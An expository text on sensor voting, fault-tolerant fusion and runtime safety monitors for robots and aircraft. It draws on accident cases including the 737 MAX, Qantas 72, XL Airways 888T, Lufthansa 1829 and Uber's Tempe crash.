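A controller often needs a number, such as a distance or an angle, rather than a yes or no. With three readings, it can use the median, the middle value. If three range finders report 10.0, 10.1 and 50 metres, their average is 23.4 metres, which none of them measured, but the median is 10.1 metres.

One faulty sensor out of three cannot move the median outside the range of the two good readings. If the faulty reading is the highest or lowest, the median is the good reading closest to it. If the faulty reading falls between the good ones, it can be the median, but it is then close to the truth. More generally, the median of 2f + 1 sensors tolerates f faulty ones.

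If a failed sensor stays in the vote, a second failure could give the faulty sensors a majority. Controllers therefore often remove a sensor that stays too far from the others for too long, using the gates and persistence times described earlier. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on Qantas flight 72, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), describes such a scheme on the Airbus A330. The flight control computers used the median of three units for most flight data. If one unit's value stayed beyond a threshold from the median for a set time, the computers rejected the relevant part of that unit for the rest of the flight, without alerting the pilots.

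The median does not account for how precise each sensor is. Keith Marzullo published a method in 1990 that does, by representing each reading as an interval that must contain the true value if the sensor is working. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The method returns the range between the lowest and highest points that lie in at least that many intervals.

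Suppose the camera software puts a person 2.6 to 3.4 metres from the robot, an ultrasonic sensor gives 3.2 to 3.8 metres, and the lidar gives 3.7 to 3.9. If at most one sensor is wrong, the true distance must lie in at least two of these intervals. The ultrasonic interval overlaps the camera's between 3.2 and 3.4 metres and the lidar's between 3.7 and 3.8. The camera and lidar intervals don't overlap, so one of those two sensors must be wrong, but the controller can't tell which from these readings. Marzullo's method returns 3.2 to 3.8 metres, and a cautious controller would plan for a person at 3.2. Taking the median of the three midpoints would instead give 3.5 metres, which lies in only one interval and so can't be right if at most one sensor is wrong.

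The software can detect that at least two sensors are wrong when no point lies in two of the three intervals, but it cannot detect two wrong sensors that agree. If the camera and the ultrasonic sensor both missed the person and measured the shelf behind at five metres, the method would return about five metres and treat the correct lidar reading as faulty.

### A unit that gives different answers to different listeners

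Voting gets harder when several computers each combine the readings, because they may not all receive the same ones. A unit with a failing output circuit can produce a voltage so close to the boundary between 0 and 1 that one computer reads it as 0 and another as 1. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease analysed this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) and proved that, if the messages are unsigned, a system needs at least 3f + 1 units to tolerate f faulty ones.

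Three units are too few to handle one fault. Suppose a camera unit sends its decision to a wheel controller and an arm controller, which then compare what they received. The wheel controller received "stop", but the arm controller reports receiving "go". Either the camera unit sent conflicting messages or the arm controller is misreporting. The wheel controller cannot distinguish these cases, so it has to obey "stop" in case the camera unit is healthy. By the same reasoning, the arm controller has to obey "go" if it received "go". If the camera unit is the faulty one, the two healthy controllers will therefore do different things.

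Adding a fourth unit, such as a brake controller, solves the problem if each of the three controllers passes on what it received and then follows the majority. If the faulty camera unit sends "stop" to two controllers and "go" to the third, all three end up with the same set of messages and choose "stop". If the camera unit works and sends "stop" to everyone, but the brake controller passes on the wrong message, the wheel and arm controllers each still have two "stop" messages out of three. Tolerating two faulty units takes seven units in total. These minimums do not apply if units sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, because a unit then cannot alter a message it passes on without being caught.

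This only ensures that the healthy controllers agree with one another. If the camera unit misses a person and sends "go" to every controller, they will all agree on "go" and the robot will drive into the person.

### The Boeing 737 MAX used one sensor at a time

All four aviation cases involve the angle of attack, the angle between an aircraft's wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Airliners measure it with small vanes on the fuselage that swing to line up with the airflow.

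The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically trimmed the aircraft nose-down at high angles of attack, used only one of them on any given flight, so its voting arrangement was one-out-of-one (1oo1).

On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left vane's reading was about 21 degrees higher than the right one's. MCAS responded to the false reading by trimming the nose down, and did so again after the pilots trimmed it back up. The cycle continued until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 final report that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated the vane. In March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

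The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a redesign in November 2020. The flight control computers now compare the readings from the two vanes and disable MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome its trim by pulling on the control column.

MCAS therefore now acts only when both vanes agree, which is 2oo2 voting. This makes it more likely to do nothing when action is needed, as the table shows for a robot's stop. The trade-off is reasonable because the 737 MAX can fly acceptably with MCAS switched off. A function that has to keep working after one vane fails would need a third source. Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and redundancy* (2019) points out that even three vanes can fail to protect an aircraft, because two bad ones can outvote the good one.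 It reports two such events on the Airbus A320 and A321, one of them fatal.

### Qantas 72 and the 1.2-second gap

The Airbus A330 flying as Qantas flight 72 had three angle-of-attack vanes, each connected to a separate unit that processed flight data. On 7 October 2008, a fault in only one of those units made the aircraft pitch down twice over the Indian Ocean.

The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when unit 1 began to send brief false values (spikes) in all of its flight data. It labelled the false angles of attack as valid. The other two units worked normally throughout. The true angle of attack was about 2.3 degrees, while unit 1's spikes in that value reached 50.6. The median of the three would have stayed close to 2.3, but the A330's computers did not use the median for angle of attack.

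Vane 1 was on the left side of the fuselage, and vanes 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both right-hand vanes could be wrong by a similar amount and outvote the left one, even if it was the most accurate. Airbus's computers therefore used the average of vanes 1 and 2, one from each side, and used all three to check for faults. If vane 1 or vane 2 moved too far from the median of the three, the computers ignored the current readings of both and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

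This handled nearly every fault. If vane 1's reading jumped and stayed wrong, the computers rejected its unit after one second and switched to vanes 2 and 3 before the 1.2 seconds ended. If the reading was wrong only briefly, it had recovered by then. The computers therefore accepted the next average of vanes 1 and 2 without checking it against vane 3 or applying the usual limit on how quickly the value could change. A pair of spikes got through because the first lasted less than a second, too short for the computers to reject the unit, and the second was present when the 1.2 seconds ended.

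Airbus used simulations to reproduce the recorded movements of the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch an aircraft up or down. The first pitch-down matched a second spike that lasted about 400 milliseconds after the computers began using the readings again. The computers averaged 50.6 and 2.3 degrees to get an angle of attack of about 26 degrees. They reacted as if the aircraft was close to stalling and moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the pitch.

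The pitch-down threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. A second, less severe pitch-down followed within three minutes, and the pilots diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

The A330 also had redundant computers, but they didn't help. Three primary computers could each take control, and each had two channels that ran software from different teams and checked each other's calculations. But the teams had worked from the same specification, so every channel would accept the second spike. The channels sampled unit 1's data at slightly different times, so they calculated different elevator positions and detected the discrepancy. They treated it as a computer fault, and healthy computers gave up functions they could have kept performing. Much as in the Byzantine case, two channels received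 different data from the same faulty unit.

According to the ATSB (2011), Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that incorrect data from any one unit would not affect it. The faulty unit's manufacturer also agreed to improve the unit's self-test, although investigators never established exactly what triggered the spikes.

This does not show that the original scheme was careless. The ATSB found no other case of this flaw affecting an aircraft's path in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340, and that rate was within the certification limits for an event of its severity. Airbus had also identified a more obvious weakness, that two similar simultaneous errors would cause the computers to reject the correct vane. It had judged a simultaneous failure of two units to be "extremely improbable", a certification term for less than one event in a billion flight hours.

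### Two frozen vanes on XL Airways 888T

Two vanes failed together on a different Airbus model, the A320, seven weeks after the Qantas accident. XL Airways flight 888T was a flight to check the aircraft's systems before the airline returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. It took off from Perpignan, in southern France, on 27 November 2008 with seven people on board.

*Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reproduces long extracts from the final report by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA). Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without protecting the angle-of-attack vanes. Water got inside the housings of sensors 1 and 2 and froze while the aircraft cruised at about 32,000 feet. The two vanes stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Sensor 3 was still working. The same rinse had affected both stuck vanes,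 so a calculation that treated them as independent would have wrongly made this coincidence look almost impossible.

The monitoring system raised no alarm about the vanes, because the two stuck readings were nearly identical and plausible for cruising flight. The pilots then tested the protections meant to prevent a stall. Airbus's manual for such flights calls for this test at 14,000 feet, but they began it at about 4,000. As the aircraft slowed, its real angle of attack rose, but the readings from vanes 1 and 2 stayed at about 4 degrees, so the protections did not activate. The frozen readings also made the minimum speeds on the pilots' displays too low.

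The aircraft had slowed to 99 knots when a stall warning sounded. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the warning came from sensor 3. One good vane could therefore trigger the warning but not the protections. The captain applied full power, but by then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to its full nose-up position. The trim and engine thrust together pitched the nose up more strongly than he could counter with the sidestick. The aircraft crashed into the sea about a minute after the first warning, killing everyone on board.

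Satcom Guru treats the accident as a flaw in majority voting, which is fair for the protections. But the aircraft also had analytical redundancy, in the form of a check that did not depend on comparing vanes. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, while another subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. The frozen vanes made the two estimates disagree, a conflict that comparing vanes 1 and 2 could not detect. The message "CHECK GW" (gross weight) appeared on a cockpit unit, but the crew did not notice it.

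The BEA recommendations that Flight Safety Foundation describes concerned how crews learn that the flight controls have changed mode and how pilots train to recover from an approaching stall, but did not include a change to the voting.

### The same failure in reverse on Lufthansa 1829

Six years later, two frozen vanes caused an Airbus to dive unnecessarily. Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 with 109 people on board, took off from Bilbao on 5 November 2014. According to an interim report by Germany's accident investigator, BFU (2015), vanes 1 and 2 froze during the climb, at an angle of attack of about 4.5 degrees. Examination of the sensors found no contamination or damage that would explain why they froze.

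The stuck readings did no harm at first. The protection acts when the measured angle of attack passes a limit, and that limit falls as the aircraft gets faster. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot near 31,000 feet, the limit had fallen to 4.2 degrees, slightly below the frozen reading. The computers began pushing the nose down to reduce the angle. The true angle fell, but the frozen vanes could not register the change, so the computers kept pushing.

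The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The co-pilot pulled the sidestick back as far as three-quarters of its travel, but the descent continued. The captain then took over, pulled it all the way back, and levelled off at about 27,000 feet. This worked because full backward stick commands the highest angle the computers allow, which was 5.8 degrees when the dive began, above the frozen reading. But that maximum also falls as speed increases. If it drops below the frozen reading, even full backward stick commands an angle lower than the reading. The European Aviation Safety Agency directive *AD 2015-0135R3* (2015) confirms that in the worst case the pilots could not stop the nose-down movement with the sidestick.

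The computers rejected vane 3 about a minute after the dive began, so the dive did not start because two frozen vanes had outvoted a good one, as people often describe it. As long as vanes 1 and 2 were both available, the computers used only those two for their calculations and used vane 3 just for monitoring. Taking the median of all three would not have prevented the dive, since two of the three readings were frozen at almost the same value.

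The monitoring was also bound to identify the good vane as the faulty one, because it compared each reading with the average of all three. If the true angle was 1.5 degrees and both frozen vanes read 4.5, the average was 3.5. The correct reading was then 2 degrees from the average, while each frozen reading was only 1 degree from it. Whenever two of three sensors are wrong by the same amount, the correct sensor is twice as far from the average as they are, so it reaches any threshold first.

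The people involved were misled in the same way for a while. The aircraft's display showed a fault in angle-of-attack sensor 3. Technicians on the ground suggested by text message that the crew check the three sensors' values and turn off unit 3 if necessary. The crew turned it off, found that this made no difference and turned it back on. The technicians then looked at the values and suggested that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen. All this time, the captain had to hold the sidestick more than halfway back to keep the aircraft level.

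Nearly an hour after the dive, the crew turned off unit 2. The computers had already rejected unit 3. That left only one unit, so the computers switched to a mode without the angle-of-attack protection. The captain no longer had to hold the stick back, and the autopilot worked again. The computers' mistaken rejection of the good vane had helped end the emergency. The aircraft landed safely, and no one was hurt.

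The first fix was a procedure in which pilots turn off two of the three units, which disables the protection. A flight-manual revision that accompanied EASA's *EAD 2012-0264-E* (2012) already contained a similar instruction for some A320-family aircraft, but the Lufthansa crew had searched their handbook and found nothing that applied. EASA later allowed operators to remove the procedure from aircraft with certain combinations of vanes and flight control computers. A rule published by the US Department of Transportation required airlines to replace certain sensors on the larger A330 and A340.

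In both cases, the frozen vanes gave a reading of about 4 degrees. On 888T, the true angle was much higher, so the protection failed to activate when it was needed. On Lufthansa 1829, the true angle was lower, so the protection activated needlessly. In the formulas for robots, a needless activation is a spurious trip and counts as an inconvenience, because the robot just stops. An aircraft's protection pitches the nose down, so a needless activation can be as dangerous as a missed one.

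### Why a different kind of sensor helps more than another copy

Voting protects a machine very well against a single, independent fault that makes one reading stand out. For most of the A330's flight data, this meant that one bad unit could not mislead the computers. But voting cannot correct an error that most of the sensors share. On Air France 447, the Flight Safety Foundation reports, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed and made several data sources unreliable at the same time.

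The earlier arithmetic shows how much a different kind of sensor could help. Two identical sensors under 1oo2, with 5 percent of their misses sharing a cause, miss 51 dangers in a million. Adding a third identical sensor, and letting any of the three stop the robot, reduces this only to 50. If the designer instead replaced one of the original two with an equally reliable sensor that works on a different physical principle, so that only 0.5 percent of misses shared a cause, the pair would miss about 6 in a million.

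The different sensor can be less reliable than the one it replaced and still improve the pair. If it misses 1 danger in 100, ten times as many as the sensor it replaced, but shares no causes of failure with the other one, the pair misses 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 dangers in a million. That is a fifth as many as two copies of the better sensor would miss. These figures are illustrative, and a designer would have to estimate them for the particular sensors and surroundings, but the result will be similar wherever shared causes account for most of the remaining risk.

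For the warehouse robot, adding an ultrasonic sensor to the lidar would be better than adding a second lidar, which would probably miss the same glass doors. However, the ultrasonic sensor may cause more needless stops. If it raised false alarms on 5 percent of trips, a 1oo2 rule would stop the robot needlessly on about 6 percent of them, three times as often as with two lidars. Any weakness in software that interpreted both sensors would also still affect both.

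A computer can estimate angle of attack without a vane, using quantities such as airspeed, weight and acceleration, which water in a vane's housing would not affect. European regulators pressed Boeing to add a third source of angle-of-attack data to the 737 MAX, and Boeing agreed to develop one that calculates the angle from other measurements. The A320 that crashed near Perpignan already compared vane data with other measurements in its weight check. But the result was used only for a message that the pilots had to notice, and the protections continued to rely on the frozen vanes.

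## Deciding whether to carry out a proposed action when the evidence conflicts

In the warehouse aisle, the camera reports a person, the lidar reports a clear path, and the controller must accept or reject the planner's command to move forward. Under a 1oo2 vote, the robot would stop. But the vote doesn't account for how often each sensor errs or how much harm each wrong decision would cause. With estimates of both, the controller can calculate the probability that someone is there, then compare the expected harm of moving with that of stopping.

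### The chance that someone is there

Suppose someone is in the robot's path on 1 percent of trips. The camera software detects 95 percent of people and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of clear trips. The lidar detects 90 percent of people and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of clear trips. Assume for now that the two sensors err independently.

Over 100,000 trips, a person is in the path on 1,000. The camera detects the person on 950 of these, and the lidar misses the person on a tenth of those 950, or 95. The path is clear on the other 99,000 trips. The camera raises a false alarm on 1,980 of them, and the lidar correctly reports "clear" on about 1,960 of those. The camera therefore reports a person while the lidar reports "clear" on about 2,055 trips, and a person is there on 95 of them, or 4.6 percent.

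Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in one line. It multiplies the odds that someone is there by a factor for each reading, which is how likely that reading is with a person present divided by how likely it is without one:

(1/99) × (0.95/0.02) × (0.10/0.99) ≈ 0.048

Odds of 0.048 to 1 correspond to a probability of 4.6 percent. The camera's report multiplies the odds by 47.5, and the lidar's "clear" divides them by about 10. The table gives the results for all four combinations.

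| Camera | Lidar | Trips per 100,000 | Chance that someone is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 875 | 97.7% |
| Person | Clear | 2,055 | 4.6% |
| Clear | Person | 1,015 | 4.4% |
| Clear | Clear | 96,055 | 0.005% |

### When stopping is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that someone is there, L the loss from hitting them, and S the loss from stopping, such as delay and the work of restarting the robot. L and S have to be in the same units. If the robot moves, its expected loss is p × L. If it stops, it loses S whether or not anyone was there. It should therefore stop if

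p × L > S

or, equivalently, if p is greater than S/L.

If hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as stopping, S/L is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.1 percent. The robot should stop, because 4.6 percent is far above that. If hitting someone is only 20 times as bad, S/L is 0.05 and the threshold is 5 percent, so the robot should move, given the same evidence. That ratio might suit a light, padded robot that could only nudge someone, or a place where a sudden stop would itself endanger people.

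For a heavy robot, even a ratio of 1,000 is too low. If a stop costs the warehouse a dollar's worth of time, a serious injury would count as a loss of only $1,000. If L is instead a million times S, the threshold is one in a million. The chance that someone is there when both sensors report "clear" is about 50 times that, so the robot would never move. This is the right result, because one pair of readings from sensors this unreliable is too little evidence for driving at a speed that could seriously injure someone. The designer has to reduce p by collecting more evidence, or reduce L by making the robot slower or softer.

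### Slowing down and looking again

Slowing reduces L, because an impact would be gentler and the robot has longer to notice a person and stop. Suppose that slowing itself causes a fifth of the loss that stopping does and reduces the expected harm by 90 percent. If S is 1 and L is 20, the expected loss at p = 4.6 percent is 0.92 from continuing at full speed, 1 from stopping and 0.29 from slowing. Slowing is the best option, although under the rule with only two options the robot would have continued at full speed. If L is 1,000, the expected loss from slowing is 4.8, so stopping is still better.

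The robot can also pause and take new readings. If both sensors now report "clear", p falls from 4.6 to about 0.025 percent, below the 0.1 percent threshold, and the robot can go. If the camera reports a person again and the lidar doesn't, p rises to about 19 percent. Suppose the loss from a pause is a tenth of S, the loss from a full stop, after which someone has to restart the robot. With L at 1,000 times S, pausing and then applying the rule has an expected loss of about 0.4 S. This is well below the loss from stopping at once, because both sensors report "clear" on about 93 percent of second readings.

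This calculation assumes that errors in the second reading are independent of errors in the first. A camera that misidentifies a life-size figure printed on a carton as a person will repeat the error if it takes another image from the same place. A second reading is more informative if it comes from another angle or a different kind of sensor.

A robot can plan for several possible outcomes before it knows which one is real. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways of handling an uncertain event. A reactive controller follows its normal plan until it detects the event, then switches to a fallback. A proactive controller plans a separate branch for each possible outcome, and all the branches start the same way until the evidence is expected to show which one applies. The warehouse robot could plan one branch that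 passes the suspected person's position and another that stops short of it. Both would begin with the same slow approach, so the robot wouldn't have to choose until it had a better view.

### Where the estimates fail

The 1 percent prior is an average over all trips. If the chance of meeting someone rises to 10 percent during a shift change, the same conflicting readings mean a 35 percent chance that someone is there. The sensors' error rates are also averages. In an aisle where people mostly crouch to reach low shelves, a lidar that scans at waist height might miss 60 percent of them instead of 10 percent. With the 1 percent prior, p would then be about 23 percent.

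The independence assumption causes the most serious errors when the sensors agree. If the lidar missed half of the people the camera missed, perhaps because pallets hid them from both, the chance that someone is there after two "clear" readings would be about five times the figure in the table. The robot relies on the table's figure for 96 percent of its trips.

L and S are partly matters of judgement. L covers everything from a bruise to a death. S may be low for one stop, but staff may start overriding stops if needless ones are frequent. The warehouse's owner bears S, while the worker bears most of L, so an owner who sets both numbers has a reason to set L too low.

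Instead of putting a value on injury, a designer can limit its probability. Zheng and colleagues do this by seeking the best performance subject to a probability of at least 1 − ε that the vehicle always stays safe. Someone still has to choose ε, and the calculation depends on p as much as before. Zheng and colleagues also mention that software might treat another driver's behaviour as certain once its estimated probability passes a threshold, with 0.95 as an illustration. That threshold would be dangerous in the warehouse. When the camera and lidar conflict, the probability that the aisle is empty is 95.4 percent, so the robot would treat it as empty and drive on.

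### The conflict monitor in a traffic-signal cabinet

Because such estimates can be badly wrong, engineers often put a safety monitor between the main controller and the hardware it commands. One of the simplest is the conflict monitor in a traffic-signal cabinet. The main controller times the lights, responds to waiting traffic and may coordinate with other junctions. The monitor only measures the voltages on the wires to the lamps and compares them with a fixed list of traffic movements that can safely have a green light at the same time.

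If two conflicting movements both have a green light for more than a fraction of a second, the monitor disconnects the controller from the lamps and sets the junction flashing, often red in every direction. Drivers then treat it as an all-way stop. This is a lockout, because a technician has to reset the monitor before normal operation resumes.

Because the monitor measures the lamp circuits, not the controller's commands, it can detect a short circuit or a stuck switch as well as a software error, without having to identify the cause. But it has no information about cars or pedestrians, and it will let traffic onto a collision course if someone has listed two crossing movements as compatible.

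A robot's monitor has to work out what could happen after each command, because no short list of forbidden commands could account for the robot's surroundings. For example, driving at 1.5 metres per second is harmless in an empty aisle but dangerous with a person a metre ahead.

### The Simplex architecture

Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarises a 2001 paper of the same name in which the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed the Simplex architecture. Simplex pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify. The high-performance controller normally runs the machine, but decision logic switches control to the simpler one before the machine reaches a state from which the simpler one could not recover. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes Simplex as a way to keep one algorithm's safety while gaining another's features.

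Foo illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified bubble sort, a slow method, but not the faster quicksort. They can run quicksort first and pass its output to bubble sort, which corrects any errors in the order and has almost nothing to do if quicksort worked. A larger example is the Boeing 777, whose flight-control software has a sophisticated new controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

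Sha argued for Simplex partly because the alternative, in which separate teams write several versions of the software and the versions vote, divides the development effort. In his simplified model, a program's reliability is e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent on it. If C is 1 and E is 10, a single program works 90.5 percent of the time. If three teams split that effort equally, each version works 74.1 percent of the time, and a majority of them is right only 83.3 percent of the time, even if their errors are independent. But by the same formula, three versions do better once E exceeds about 22, when a single program fails less than 5 percent of the time. Safety-critical software should be far more reliable than that, so the model is a weak argument against voting. Shared errors are a stronger argument, and Foo notes that engineers have no reliable way to measure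 them.

The decision logic depends on the difference between safe states and recoverable ones. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint, and recoverable if the backup controller can keep the machine safe from then on. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second and can brake at 1.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 75 centimetres to stop. If a person is 70 centimetres ahead, the robot's state is admissible because it has not hit anyone, but it is not recoverable because even if the robot brakes immediately, it will hit the person unless they move.

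The monitor therefore has to intervene earlier, with a margin for what could happen before its next check. At 50 checks a second, the robot travels 3 centimetres between checks. If the range reading can be wrong by 20 centimetres, the backup controller should take over when the measured distance falls to 98 centimetres.

For more complicated machines, engineers can calculate a recoverable region from a Lyapunov function, a quantity that the backup controller always reduces. The function often has the form xᵀPx, where x lists the machine's deviations from its target state and P is a matrix of weights. The states for which xᵀPx is less than 1 form an ellipsoid. If the whole ellipsoid lies within the machine's safety limits, the backup controller can keep the machine inside it. Foo describes how to find the largest such ellipsoid with standard optimisation software.

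This guarantee holds only while the monitor is running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that both the safety controller and the decision module must run in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. Running the monitor on separate hardware helps, as does a brake that stays released only while the monitor keeps signaling, like the relay in Hadaway's conventional circuit.

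### Adjusting a command with a barrier function

Simplex replaces one controller's commands with another's. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts that switch with filters that intervene gradually. Many of these use a control barrier function, written h(x), which is zero or positive when the machine is in its safe set and negative when it is not. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

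dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

where α is a positive constant. This lets h shrink, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero, so that a machine that starts in the safe set stays there. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to what the main controller asked for.

Suppose the warehouse robot has to stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. If d is the distance between them in metres, h is d − 0.5. Driving straight towards the person at speed v reduces h at the rate v, so with α set at 1 per second the inequality becomes v ≤ d − 0.5. When the person is 3 metres away, the limit is 2.5 metres per second, which doesn't affect a robot that travels at 1.5. The limit falls to 1 metre per second at 1.5 metres and to 0.1 metres per second at 0.6 metres.

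If the person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the limit becomes v ≤ d − 1.5, and the robot has to back away once they are less than 1.5 metres apart. A filter that treats people as stationary would let the robot keep moving forward.

This simple h also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. If someone steps out 1 metre ahead of a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, the filter requires the robot to slow to 0.5 metres per second at once, which its brakes cannot do. A better h also subtracts the braking distance, here 0.75 metres, giving 1 − 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. The negative value means that the robot is already outside its safe set, so the inequality no longer guarantees anything. Full braking would still stop the robot 25 centimetres from the person, which is less than the required half metre.

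### Allowing a command only if a safe manoeuvre remains

A controller can also check, before accepting each command, that the robot could still stop safely after carrying it out. Suppose the planner proposes to drive forward for another fiftieth of a second. The monitor adds a full-braking manoeuvre after that command and checks that the robot would stop without leaving the floor it has confirmed to be clear. If so, the monitor allows the command and stores the braking manoeuvre. Otherwise, it rejects the command and carries out the manoeuvre it stored in the previous cycle. A robot that starts at rest therefore always has a checked way to stop.

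*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) proves a general form of this result. The decision module accepts a sequence of commands only if carrying it out from the machine's present state would keep the machine permanently safe. Bad proposals from the main controller or from the controller that proposes backup manoeuvres fail this check, so the machine stays safe whatever either controller does. Engineers can therefore leave both controllers unverified, provided that the check is correct.

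A module that rejected every new command would also pass this safety test, so the paper adds a second requirement, called transparency. The paper proves that the main controller keeps control throughout if all its commands are recoverable and both the backup planner and the decision module are optimal. A real module will sometimes reject a harmless command, which counts as a spurious trip.

The braking plan works because standing still is a permanently safe state for the warehouse robot, at least with respect to collisions. A machine that cannot stop safely needs a plan that ends in a different safe state.

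### When the monitor relies on the same wrong sensors

All these guarantees depend on the machine's present state, so they fail if the monitor has that state wrong. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a form of Simplex in which both controllers receive the necessary sensor data and calculate their own commands. Suppose the warehouse robot merges its sensor data into a map that favours the lidar, and both controllers and the monitor use that map. The map shows the aisle as empty, including all the floor needed for braking, so the monitor approves the command and the robot drives into the person without violating any rule in its software.

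Giving the monitor a copy of the same perception software would not help much, because both copies would make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception instead of control, so that machine-learning and safety components together determine what is around the vehicle.

The monitor can also permit fewer actions when sensors conflict. Zheng and colleagues describe a vehicle whose view of part of the road is blocked. Fewer states count as safe because someone might be in the hidden area, even though the vehicle's brakes and steering are unchanged. If a robot's camera and lidar disagree about whether a person is ahead, its monitor could similarly treat the person's possible position as occupied and allow only commands that leave the robot able to stop before reaching it. The robot could then approach slowly for a second look, and it would not need to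 decide which sensor was right before it had to brake.

That still does not protect a person whom both sensors miss, because there is then no conflict to detect. A proof about braking distance does not show that the perception software will recognise that person. Zheng and colleagues find that designers usually handle physical hazards with formal guarantees, but rely heavily on testing for cases where a vehicle misinterprets what it detects or meets something outside its training data.

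### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo XC90, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

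The driving system reported no sensor failures. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead, and tracked her until the crash. But it kept changing its classification of her and never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
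| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from the usual goal of objects in its class. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system discarded its past positions, and so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was crossing the road. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the system did not assign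 the goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could, however, predict a crossing from a pedestrian's speed if it tracked the pedestrian consistently.

The decision to slow down depended on the probability that the object would enter the car's lane, and the object's successive positions were good evidence about that. Hitting a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian at 44 miles per hour is a disaster, so L was very large under every label and the classification did not need to be settled.

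At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around what it took for a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so and detected an emergency, but it then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay for situations that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the delay, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. Uber said it was concerned that false alarms could cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres.

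A persistence check is reasonable when waiting adds little risk. The warehouse robot travels 15 centimetres while it waits for two more readings, but this car travelled about 19 metres during its one-second delay. Even after the delay, the system would not have braked hard, because it used maximum braking only if that could prevent a collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown. This rule did not account for the harm that braking can prevent by reducing the speed of an impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

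Removing only the delay might have made a modest difference. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking 1.2 seconds before impact within the system's existing limits would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 miles per hour, or to a little over 20 with the faster build-up of deceleration, 20 metres per second cubed, that Uber adopted afterwards. The system's failure to recognise during the previous 4.4 seconds that the pedestrian was crossing mattered far more.

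Volvo had built the car with something close to a safety monitor, an automatic emergency braking system that used its own radar and camera and could brake for pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not assign priority when both sent commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real system might have done worse.

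With Volvo's system off, the operator was the only remaining check, and her phone was streaming a television show during the trip. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. Its emphasis on her seems fair for that night, but a design that depends on one person's constant attention is fail-dangerous if that attention is likely to lapse. The board noted that people monitor automation less well when it rarely fails.

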